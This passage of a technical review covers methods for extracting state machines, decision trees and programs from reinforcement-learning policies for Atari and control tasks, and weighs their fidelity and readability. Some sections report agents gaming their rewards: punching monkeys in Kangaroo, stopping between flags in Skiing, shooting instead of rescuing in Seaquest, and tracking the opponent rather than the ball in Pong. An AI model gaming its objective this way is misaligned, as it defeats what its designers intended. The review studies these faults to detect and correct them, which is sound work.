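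John Kolen argued in 1994 that this problem is hard to avoid, because similar hidden states can move far apart over time. Wang and colleagues tested the objection on seven simple languages and reported that extraction was stable whatever the initial hidden state. Most of the extracted machines were as accurate as their networks, and some were more accurate on long strings. The more accurate machines must disagree with their networks on some of those strings, which makes them less faithful to the networks. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), however, reports that clusters can cross the boundaries between true states and that the result depends heavily on the clustering method.

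In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) applied clustering to a policy learned from reward. Their network estimates Q-values for Atari games from the last few frames and has no other memory. They recorded the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer for 120,000 game situations and reduced them to two coordinates with t-SNE, which places similar examples close together on a map. They added the network's estimate of future reward as a third coordinate, then grouped the situations into 15 to 25 clusters with a modified k-means that also used the moments just before and after each situation, so that each cluster would cover a continuous stretch of play.

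In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, some clusters covered digging a tunnel on the left side and others covered keeping the ball above the bricks. Play moved from the first group to the second only when the tunnel was finished. But people had to look at the images to name the clusters, and Zahavy and colleagues warn that one cluster can contain several real situations, which makes the transitions out of it look random.

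### Discrete bottlenecks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, make the network itself use a finite set of states. Their white-box method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its observation features and hidden states.
2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states. Every unit in an autoencoder's narrowest layer, the bottleneck, must take the value −1, 0 or 1.
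3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that features and hidden states pass through the bottlenecks at every step. If necessary, fine-tune the network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the altered network and record every transition between bottleneck codes. Each code for the hidden state becomes a state of the machine, and each code for the features becomes an observation.
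5. Minimise the machine by merging states, and then observations, that have the same effect.

Before rounding, each bottleneck unit applies the function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). This is almost flat around zero, which makes the value 0 easier to learn. An input of 0.2 gives 0.03, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary tanh unit. Rounding has no useful gradient because a small change in its input usually leaves the output the same. Training therefore calculates gradients as if there were no rounding.

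A bottleneck of 64 such units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible codes, but a network uses very few of them. Koul and colleagues recorded 380 in Pong.

Minimisation first groups states with the same action. It then splits any group in which the same observation leads two members to different groups, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. In the robot's machine, A and B start in one group, but a junction leads A to C and B to D, so they separate. If the recording had produced a second state with the same action and transitions as A, the two would stay together.

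### Tests with a known answer

Koul and colleagues first used tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In one family of tasks, the environment is in one of four modes, and at every step the policy receives a number between 0 and 1 and has to output the current mode. In "Amnesia", the policy can always tell the mode from the number. In "Blind", the number is uninformative, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the policy can track them by counting steps. In "Tracker", the policy can tell the mode from the number only when the mode begins, so it must both use the number and count steps.

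| Task | States recorded | States after minimising | Observations after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | 12–13 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 10, or 50 in one case | 4 |

The ranges cover different bottleneck sizes. They omit one result for Blind, printed as five states before minimising and ten after, which must be a misprint because merging cannot add states. All the machines matched the known answer except the one with 50 states, which scored 98%. A policy earns a reward in these tasks only if it is right at every step. The networks and the other machines were always right in the tests, so those machines had 100% fidelity on the test episodes.

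The second set of tests used the same seven languages as Wang and colleagues' study, with "accept" and "reject" as the actions. The recorded machines had between 13 and 316 states, and minimising usually reduced them to the correct number, between two and five. For the fifth language, which requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, the larger bottleneck produced the correct four-state machine, but the smaller one produced a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy. The sixth language needs three states, but the best machine had 11. A few wrong transitions can make a machine much larger, because minimisation preserves them along with the right ones.

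### Scores and sizes on Atari games

For the Atari games, Koul and colleagues trained the autoencoders on play that included random moves, to cover more situations. These are the results with 64 units in the bottleneck for hidden states and 100 in the one for observations:

| Game | Network's score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States, before and after minimising | Observations, before and after minimising |
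|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 → 4 | 374 → 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 → 8 | 1,502 → 29 |

In four games the machine plays as well as the network. In Breakout it loses almost half the score, which Koul and colleagues attribute to situations that are rare in the training data. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press "fire" to continue, and the machine never does. This can't explain the whole loss, because Zahavy and colleagues put the value of a complete wall at 448 points. With a score of 423, the machine must have failed to clear the first wall in at least some games.

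Koul and colleagues report scores for these games but not how often each machine chooses the same action as its network, so the machines' fidelity is unknown.

### Which policies use memory

The machines for Freeway and Bowling have a single observation, so their actions don't depend on the screen. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the policy always moves up. In Bowling, it plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play. The evidence that these policies don't use the screen is strong, because the observation bottleneck gave the same code for every image even before minimisation. The altered network therefore had no information from the screen, and its score stayed the same.

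Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy for Pong, by contrast, needs no memory. With most bottleneck sizes, the minimal machine has three states, one for each action, and the current observation alone determines the next state and therefore the action. The policies for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing appear to use both memory and observations.

The conclusion about Pong is less certain. The machine had 374 observation codes for 380 states, so most codes probably occurred in only one or two states. A code that occurs in a single state always leads to the same next state, so it seems to determine the action by itself. But a policy that only counted steps would produce the same kind of record, because these games are deterministic and the same actions always produce the same game. Showing the network an image from a different moment, while leaving its hidden state unchanged, could distinguish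 a policy that responds to the image from one that counts steps.

### Transitions that nobody recorded

The table for Pong has 380 × 374 = 142,120 entries, and the recording fills only those for pairs of states and observations that occurred in play. If only one observation had followed each state, 99.7% of the table would be blank. Koul and colleagues do not say what the machine should do when it reaches a blank entry.

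The blanks also affect minimisation. Koul and colleagues cite a 1959 algorithm for machines with incomplete tables, which can merge two states if their known entries do not conflict. Suppose the robot passed red signs during the recording but never reached a junction afterwards. The entry for B and "junction" is then blank, and nothing else distinguishes B from A. The algorithm can merge them into one state that goes to C at a junction. The smaller machine reproduces every recorded step, but it no longer tracks whether the robot has passed a red sign, so the robot will turn the wrong way at the first junction after one.

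When a transition table is as empty as Pong's, minimisation can merge very different moments into one state because no recorded transition distinguishes them. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) show four Pong images that lead to the same state of a minimal machine, although a person would see four different situations. They attribute this to minimisation, which preserves the machine's behaviour but ignores what its states mean. After trying to interpret minimal machines themselves, they consider such machines a poor starting point for understanding a policy.

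### Keeping the decision points

Danesh and colleagues simplify only how the full machine is drawn. They replace a chain of states that always follow one another with a single arrow labelled with the chain's length. They also merge parallel arrows between two states and unroll loops that the machine passes through only once. They can also shorten the opening and closing stretches in which actions have no effect. The remaining states are the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

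To find out what a decision depends on, they take two images that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between them in the observation bottleneck. They then test whether the decision matters with functional pruning, which removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the machine down the most used branch instead. The removal is kept if the score does not fall by more than a set amount.

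The table shows their results with the larger bottlenecks for the games and the smaller ones for the three control tasks:

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in minimal machine | Score: full, pruned, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 21, 21, 21 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 3,060, 3,080, 3,060 |
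| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 | 1,820, 1,820, 1,820 |
| Cart-pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 500, 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −77.1, −80.7, −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 180.4, 172.2, 165 |

In the minimal machines, nearly every state is a decision point, so minimising can produce more decision points than the full machine had.

One decision point in Pong comes up once per round and leads to three different loops. The images that led to two of these loops were almost identical, and the pixels that made the difference lay around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts from a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. Someone who saw only the highlighted pixels would probably conclude that the network was following the ball. After pruning, the machine used one routine for every round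 and still won 21 to 0.

In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point, so the machine could play without using the screen as input. Danesh and colleagues got the same result with networks trained by another algorithm, R2D2. They acknowledge that a fixed list of moves always exists for a deterministic game, but point out that a network does not have to learn one.

The pruned machine shows which decisions affect the score, but it is less faithful to the network than the full machine. It leaves out, for example, the Pong network's distinction between odd and even rounds, which doesn't improve its score. A machine without decision points may explain very little. The machine for Boxing is a single sequence of 1,097 states, which amounts to a recording of one match.

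The machines also vary between studies. The full Bowling machine has 552 observation codes, while Koul and colleagues' Bowling machine has one, although both score 60 and the two groups trained their networks in much the same way.

### Tasks with random starts

In cart-pole and acrobot, each episode starts differently, so a fixed list of moves is not enough. The pruned machines for these tasks have four states, and Danesh and colleagues could explain the main ones. The cart-pole machine keeps pushing left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then switches to a state that pushes right. The acrobot machine builds up the swing by alternating between two states that push in opposite directions.

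Pruning removed only 11 of the machine's 195 decision points on Lunar Lander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land gently. Height above the ground was usually the most important feature, but Danesh and colleagues could not describe the whole machine briefly.

A minimal machine should behave exactly like the full one, and in the deterministic games their scores are always equal. But on Lunar Lander the minimal machine scored 165 and the full machine 180.4, and with a larger bottleneck they scored 147 and 204.9. Danesh and colleagues do not explain this. One likely cause is the blank entries for transitions that the recording missed. A deterministic game never reaches these transitions, but a game with a random start can, which would be a case of distribution shift, and the two machines may then act differently. Some of the gap could also be chance variation between episodes.

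When Danesh and colleagues added random variation to the Atari games, the recordings from different episodes had few states in common. They suggest that the autoencoders may divide the hidden states too finely, or that the networks may store many separate routines and use the closest match. In the second case, a small state machine could not represent the network faithfully.

### Filling in the table

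Testing every observation in every state avoids blanks in the transition table. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to do this for a recurrent network trained on strings of 0s and 1s. Starting from the initial hidden state, one feeds the network each symbol from every new state it reaches, treating hidden states that overlap as the same state. The table is complete when every symbol leads from every state to one already on the list. This is easy with two symbols but impossible with screen images, because there are too many to test.

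In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, record its observations and actions, and then train a second network to imitate it. The second network's memory can hold only one of a fixed number of nodes, and the user sets that number. The planning problems have a finite list of observations, so they can run the second network on every combination of node and observation and tabulate the action and next node. This is black-box extraction, because it never uses the first network's hidden state. The table's entries for combinations that never came up in the recording are the second network's extrapolations, and may differ from what the first would do.

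Hudák and colleagues see three drawbacks in Koul and colleagues' bottlenecks: the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory cannot change at random, and the gradients that ignore the rounding are biased. They compare their own method with Alergia, an older algorithm that arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and merges branches with statistically similar continuations. The table shows the average return on four of their seven problems, where higher is better:

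| Problem | Possible observations | Recurrent network | Alergia | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20 nodes) | 8.54 (3 nodes) |
| network-5-10-8 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11 nodes) | −12.71 (3 nodes) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5 nodes) | 0.58 (3 nodes) |
| evade-n17 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4 nodes) | 0.84 (3 nodes) |

The network's returns are estimated from 512 simulated episodes, while a verification program calculates the extracted controllers' exact expected returns from a complete model of the problem. As with VIPER's trees, the guarantee applies only to the controller. Hudák and colleagues speak of fidelity, but they compare returns and do not report how often the network and controller choose the same action.

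In these controllers, the action depends on both the node and the current observation, so their node counts are not comparable with the number of states in a Moore machine. The robot would need only two nodes, one for "red sign seen" and one for "no red sign seen". A controller with few nodes can still have a long description. With three nodes and 158,000 observations, the table for evade-n17 can have up to 474,000 entries, each with its own action probabilities. A person can understand what such a controller remembers but could not read all of its rules.

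A small memory hurts performance more when one policy has to work in many versions of an environment. Hudák and colleagues tested this on a large obstacle-avoidance problem with 7,056 versions, and the performance gap between the recurrent network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. When they let the imitating network keep continuous numbers in its memory, it performed about as well as the original, so the loss came from restricting the memory to a few nodes rather than from poor imitation.

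*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also derives a state machine from a policy's behaviour, but this machine describes the task stages that determine the reward. A policy can follow those stages without storing them in the same form in its memory.

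## Programs from policies that play Atari games

Most networks that play Atari games receive the screen as a grid of pixels. A rule such as "if pixel 14,212 is brighter than 0.4, move up" means little to a reader, and even simple ideas require very long rules. If the ball and the paddle in Pong can each be at 100 heights, "the ball is above the paddle" covers 4,950 combinations of positions, which a rule over pixels would have to distinguish from the rest. A rule that uses the two heights as numbers needs only one comparison.

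Someone therefore has to supply the objects and their relations, or train a model to find them, before extracting readable rules. Bastani and colleagues supplied them for VIPER's Pong trees. Later researchers have made this step a separate stage and written the resulting trees as short programs that people can edit.

### From pixels to relations

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents that they call SCoBots. An agent of this kind gets from the screen to an action in three stages:

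1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, position, previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. A set of functions, which people wrote in advance, computes relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses an action from the relations. A small neural network first learns this step from reward, and VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree.

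The experiments skipped the difficult part of the first stage, detecting objects in the image. The agents got the objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects with a probability of 5% and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Networks trained on these noisy object lists learned about as well as before in eight of nine games, all except Kangaroo.

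The relations helped the trees more than the networks. Leaving out the second stage made a significant difference to the networks in only one game but harmed the trees in six. A network can compute a distance in its hidden layers, but a threshold tree has to approximate the slanted border "ball height = paddle height" with a staircase of cuts, as it does with the borders between k-means clusters.

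The table compares average scores in six of the games. In the guided version, people removed the objects and relations they thought unnecessary, and in some games they also added rewards:

| Game | Network on pixels | Object agent | Guided object agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 210 | 8,503 |
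| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their agents are at least on par with pixel networks in every game, but the guided Boxing agent scored 21 points less than the pixel network. The pixel networks were also weak in some games. Their pixel network scored 13,297 in an older version of Kangaroo with the same amount of training.

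It is unclear whether the published scores belong to the trees or to the small networks they describe, and there is no figure for how often a tree and its network choose the same action. The trees were extracted from networks whose inputs were already objects and relations, not from the pixel networks, which Delfosse and colleagues trained separately for comparison.

### The Pong agents that followed the opponent

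Delfosse and colleagues found that the tree for the unguided Pong agent made decisions by comparing the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent the more reliable guide.

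The tree alone could not show that the network depended on the opponent, because a tree learner can use either of two strongly correlated features. Delfosse and colleagues therefore broke the correlation in two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in the other it is visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

When the opponent was invisible, both the pixel networks and the object agents dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this weakness. They marked the ball and both paddles, which seemed consistent with sensible play.

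The test with the invisible opponent shows that the agents need the opponent on the screen, but a network might fail it just because its training never included a screen without one. The version with the motionless opponent is more specific, since every object remains visible and only the link between the opponent and the ball is broken. Delfosse and colleagues cite the results of both versions as evidence that the importance maps were misleading.

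To fix this, they removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. So an agent doesn't need to know where the opponent is to win at Pong.

Probably none of these agents had memorised a list of moves, as the state machines in the previous section could. A quarter of the time, the versions of the games used here repeat the last action instead of the one the player chose, so the same moves no longer produce the same game.

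In Kangaroo, the problem was the reward. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to do that. With an extra reward for progress towards the top, the guided agents completed the level. Added rewards can also cause problems. In Skiing, an agent rewarded for being close to both flags of a gate learned to stop between them, so Delfosse and colleagues had to add a reward for speed.

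### Trees over differences

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-written relations with a single operation, subtraction. Their method, INTERPRETER, turns a trained network into a Python program in four steps:

1. Remove every feature that never changes, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong.
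2. Add the difference between every pair of the remaining features as a new feature.
3. Fit decision trees with a limited number of leaves in ten rounds of DAgger, and keep the tree that plays best.
4. Write the tree as nested if-else statements and merge redundant branches.

With the differences included, "the paddle is above the ball" is a single cut. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features and therefore 14,706 pairs. Removing the constant features leaves 54, which form 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the method ran out of memory in the games with the most features.

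Kohler and colleagues tested the programs on eight Atari games. With 16 nodes, the programs beat their networks in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the networks in six games and came close in the other two, including Tennis, where no program matched the network. Trees without the differences did not come close to the networks' scores, however many nodes they had. The tests compared scores, so they did not measure fidelity.

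The tests also contradict Bastani and colleagues' finding that giving more weight to serious mistakes made VIPER's Pong trees much smaller than DAgger's. Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played the original Atari game about equally well. They suggest this may be because their network did not estimate Q-values, so the weights came from its action probabilities, and because their trees also used differences and had a limit on leaves instead of depth.

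### Reading and editing the programs

One of the programs for Pong scored 15.5, slightly more than the human score of 14.6. Written out as separate rules, with "gap" for the paddle's height minus the ball's, it is this:

- IF gap ≤ −0.59 AND ball x ≤ −0.61 THEN up
- IF gap ≤ −0.81 AND ball x > −0.61 THEN down
- IF −0.81 < gap ≤ −0.59 AND ball x > −0.61 THEN stay
- IF gap > −0.59 AND ball x ≤ 0.05 AND opponent's height ≤ 0.25 THEN down
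- IF gap > −0.59 AND ball x ≤ 0.05 AND opponent's height > 0.25 THEN up
- IF gap > −0.43 AND ball x > 0.05 AND ball x − ball y > −0.20 THEN up
- OTHERWISE stay

The shortcut appears in the fourth and fifth rules, which make the paddle's direction depend on the opponent's vertical position. Kohler and colleagues replaced that position with the ball's in the one line of the program that uses it. The edited program played the normal game as well as before, and its score no longer fell when the opponent stopped moving. Delfosse and colleagues had needed to retrain the network to get the same result.

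They made a similar repair in Seaquest, where the player's submarine is supposed to rescue divers but gets points for shooting enemies. A new rule at the top of the program sends the submarine up when a condition on a diver's position holds. With this rule, the submarine saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. In Tennis, they extracted one 32-node program for play above the net and another for play below it, then added a rule to switch between them. The pair played better than a single 64-node program.

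An edited program is more useful to someone who wants to run it but less faithful to the network, which still follows the opponent or leaves the divers behind.

Kohler and colleagues write that the differences don't make the programs harder to understand, because they represent things like distance along one axis. That is true of the gap between paddle and ball, but not of every difference, because the method subtracts every feature from every other and the tree learner keeps whatever separates the actions. The sixth rule for Pong, for example, subtracts the ball's height from its horizontal position. Three conditions in the Seaquest program also mix the axes, and one of them subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height. The positions are also rescaled, so readers have to convert even a gap of −0.59 back into pixels before they can picture it.

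In a test outside Atari, INTERPRETER's program matched a policy's actions but used different conditions to choose them. The policy, a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator, applies 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program chose the same amount as the expert every time, but all five of its conditions subtract something from a nitrogen value, for example "nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5" or "nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64". An agricultural expert approved the features that the program relies on, and Kohler and colleagues present it as an interpretation of the expert's rule, although the rule as they describe it depends only on the number of days since sowing.

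### Asking people which program is clearest

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare four policies for Pong: a set of polynomials, a long list of rules from a SCoBots agent, a policy that used weighted logical rules, and INTERPRETER's Python program. The participants rated each from 0 to 10 for how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how well they could follow its choice of action, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. The Python program received the highest ratings on all four criteria.

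This is weak evidence that people understand the program. Kohler and colleagues told participants they did not have to read the policies carefully and never asked them to predict an action or find a fault, so the questionnaire measured how clear the policies looked. The study also used only one example of each kind. The Python program fits in about 15 lines and the SCoBots rules fill most of two pages, so the ratings may reflect length as much as form. The researchers acknowledge that the study was limited and want to repeat it with people outside machine learning.

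### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are expensive, and nobody could run one for thousands of programs. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, therefore measure readability by computer. They start from Zachary Lipton's idea of simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a model by hand, and use two measures:

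- The time the program takes to choose one action stands for the effort of following one decision.
- The size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it.

Following one decision can take much less work than reading the whole policy. A balanced decision tree with 64 leaves contains 63 comparisons, but a single decision uses only six of them. A small neural network uses all its weights for every decision, so following one decision takes about as much work as reading the whole network.

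Running times also depend on the software. Libraries carry out many operations at once, which makes a large model almost as fast as a small one. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out, and run them all on the same kind of processor. Without this step, policies of very different sizes had nearly the same measurements.

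Their own earlier test of INTERPRETER lacked this safeguard. It compared the speed of plain Python programs with that of neural networks run by a software library. (The 2024 paper gives the programs' average time as 79 microseconds, but its detailed results average 7.9.)

The 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues covers 16 tasks, four of them Atari games. For each task, they trained simpler models to imitate a neural network. They used 15 types and sizes of model, including linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that can combine features in a split, and small neural networks. Only about 400 of the about 40,000 policies they fitted were for Atari games.

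Which kind of policy was most readable depended on the measure. Trees were quicker to follow than neural networks, but a small network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The kind that best balanced readability and return also varied by task. It was a small neural network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong.

More readable policies did not always score worse. In Lunar Lander, simplifying the policy up to a point had no effect on the return. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy to generalise, since a small program can't fit every chance detail of the recorded play. In Seaquest, however, none of the simpler policies reached the score that counts as solving the game. Each Seaquest state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. Kohler and colleagues also fitted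 a model to predict how readable a task's good policies would be, as measured by decision time and size. The number of state features was the most important predictor of both, and by a wide margin for decision time.

They consider the two measures valid because the results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. But those studies did not use these programs, and nobody has checked whether people follow the quicker or shorter programs more accurately. Neither measure accounts for meaning. "Shark's height minus submarine's horizontal position" takes as long to compute as "paddle's height minus ball's height", and renaming a variable can change the number of bytes.

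### Cutting extracted trees down

Another way to get a short program is to extract a large tree and remove the parts that matter least. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from trees with up to 1,024 leaves, extracted in much the same way as INTERPRETER's, and compare three ways to shorten them:

- Depth pruning cuts off everything below a chosen level.
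- Impurity pruning stops splitting where nearly all the records have the same action. It measures this by 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each action.
- Adaptive pruning runs the policy, counts how often it passes through each node, and removes the nodes it visits least.

After each cut, the method also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action. Merging makes the tree shorter without changing what it does.

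A rarely visited node can still be essential, for example if it prevents a crash. Adaptive pruning therefore tests the shortened policy after every cut and accepts the cut only if the return stays above a limit:

limit = min( max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ )

R is the return before the cut, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest return allowed at all. Γ, the original return minus Δ, keeps a lucky result from raising the limit too far. Suppose the original return is 100, Δ is 5 and Φ is 80. If a policy scores 90, the next one has to reach 85, and if it scores 110, the next one has to reach 95. If removing a batch of nodes fails the test, the algorithm halves the batch and tries each half, to keep only the nodes that matter.

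Ringer and Tokic tested the method on ten control tasks, none of them Atari games. Adaptive pruning was better than the other two in most tasks. The return usually stayed fairly steady at first and then fell sharply once the tree became too small. The table shows some of the steps for the version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where a return of 200 counts as solved:

| Leaves | Return | Share of network's return |
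|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves has 97% fewer leaves than the original and a 13% lower return. It plays better than the trees with 116 and 126 leaves. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches fitted too closely to the recorded play. Chance is another possible reason, because returns vary widely between episodes. If the algorithm tests each cut on too few episodes, it will sometimes accept a harmful cut after a lucky run.

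The limit protects the return but not the tree's fidelity to the network. This kind of pruning removes branches that copy the network's behavior but don't affect the return, as it did in Danesh and colleagues' state machine for Pong. Ringer and Tokic record every cut, so a reader could see which branches were removed. They don't report how often the pruned trees agree with the network, and they acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of how well people understand a tree.

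### Programs learned without a network to copy

Someone who only wants a readable policy can also search for a program directly. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, an early example, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then used it to guide the search for a program that behaved similarly. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and transferred more easily to new environments.

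*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, a method that writes programs for job-shop scheduling without using a neural network. In job-shop scheduling, each job consists of steps that need particular machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. A program in ProRL's small language is either one of five standard scheduling rules, such as "take the shortest step first", or an if-else statement that chooses between two smaller programs. Each condition is a weighted sum of five quantities, including the share of machines that are free.

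One of the programs begins with this condition:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

LD measures how evenly the machines are loaded, AM is the share of machines available, and AO is the share of steps available. JD and ST measure how balanced the remaining job times and the shortest remaining steps are. If the condition holds, the program gives priority to the job with the most work left. With all five quantities at 0.5, the sum is 0.235, so the condition holds. If ST rises to 0.8, the sum falls to −0.317, and the program checks a second condition.

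ProRL searches on two levels. It changes part of the current program at random to get several candidates, for example by replacing a branch. For each candidate, it adjusts the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. It then keeps the best program and repeats the process. The table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones, for three sizes of problem from a standard collection:

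| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural network choosing rules | ProRL, 100 trial runs | ProRL, 10,000 trial runs | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 13.57% | 9.14% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.57% | 16.67% | 11.86% | 7.08% | 2.80% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 4.19% | 1.02% | 3.90% |

ProRL beat the neural network even with a hundredth of the training runs, and on the largest problems it also beat the solver. Hu and colleagues think the network does worse because it is rewarded only at the end of each schedule, whereas ProRL needs only the final result. They trained a separate program for each problem, so these results don't show how well one program would schedule new jobs.

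Fidelity does not apply to a program like this, because the program does not describe an earlier model. It makes the decisions itself, so its conditions are an exact account of how it chooses. But it can't be used to explain why an existing network behaves as it does. Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut in Pong by extracting a tree from a trained agent, then found the same weakness in networks that play from pixels. If they had learned a Pong program directly, it could have followed the ball from the start, and the fault in the networks might have gone unnoticed.

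Direct learning doesn't guarantee readable programs either. Hu and colleagues limit their programs to a depth of four because larger ones are hard to understand, and each condition is still a sum of five weighted quantities. People also had to choose those quantities and the five scheduling rules in advance, though Hu and colleagues hope to discover them automatically.

### When something is missing from the list of objects

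In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and a bar on the screen shows how much is left. Kohler and colleagues point out in the INTERPRETER paper that an agent can't base its decisions on the oxygen level if the list of objects doesn't include it. The maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man can cause the same problem, because an object extractor may treat them as background.

If the network receives the same list as the tree, as in SCoBots, the omission limits how well both can play but does not make the tree less faithful to the network. If the network plays from pixels, the tree does become less faithful. Suppose a network surfaces whenever the oxygen is low, and the oxygen is low in 10% of the states with a certain arrangement of sharks and divers. Without the oxygen level, the tree learner cannot distinguish these states, so it chooses the more common action for all of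 them, which is to stay down. The tree then agrees with the network in 90% of these states, but the submarine runs out of air. More leaves or more rounds of DAgger would not help, because the records do not include the oxygen level.

One could check for such gaps by training a large neural network to imitate the original policy from the list of objects. If even the large network often chooses a different action, the list probably lacks something that the original policy uses. If the network nearly always agrees with the original policy but the tree does not, the tree is too small or has the wrong kind of cuts.

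This check would miss an omission if something else on the list can take the missing object's place. Suppose a Pong network follows the ball correctly, but the object extractor fails to list the ball. The opponent's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's, so a tree could copy the network closely by following the opponent. Anyone reading the tree would conclude that the network had learned this shortcut, although the extraction had created it. Conversely, if someone removes the opponent from the list before extracting a tree from a network that follows it, the tree will use the ball instead, and the shortcut will not appear in the rules. Testing both the original network and the tree in the altered versions of Pong would reveal either mistake.

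## Rules for continuous control

The Atari programs choose from a short list of moves. Many other controllers must output a number at every step, such as the force on a cart, the angle of a ship's thruster or the power setpoint of a wind farm. If a network outputs 0.50 and a rule outputs 0.52, the actions don't match, but the rule still closely approximates the network. Researchers therefore measure fidelity by how far apart the actions are instead of counting matches. They usually use the mean squared error, which is the average of (network's action − rule's action)².

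### Steps in place of a slope

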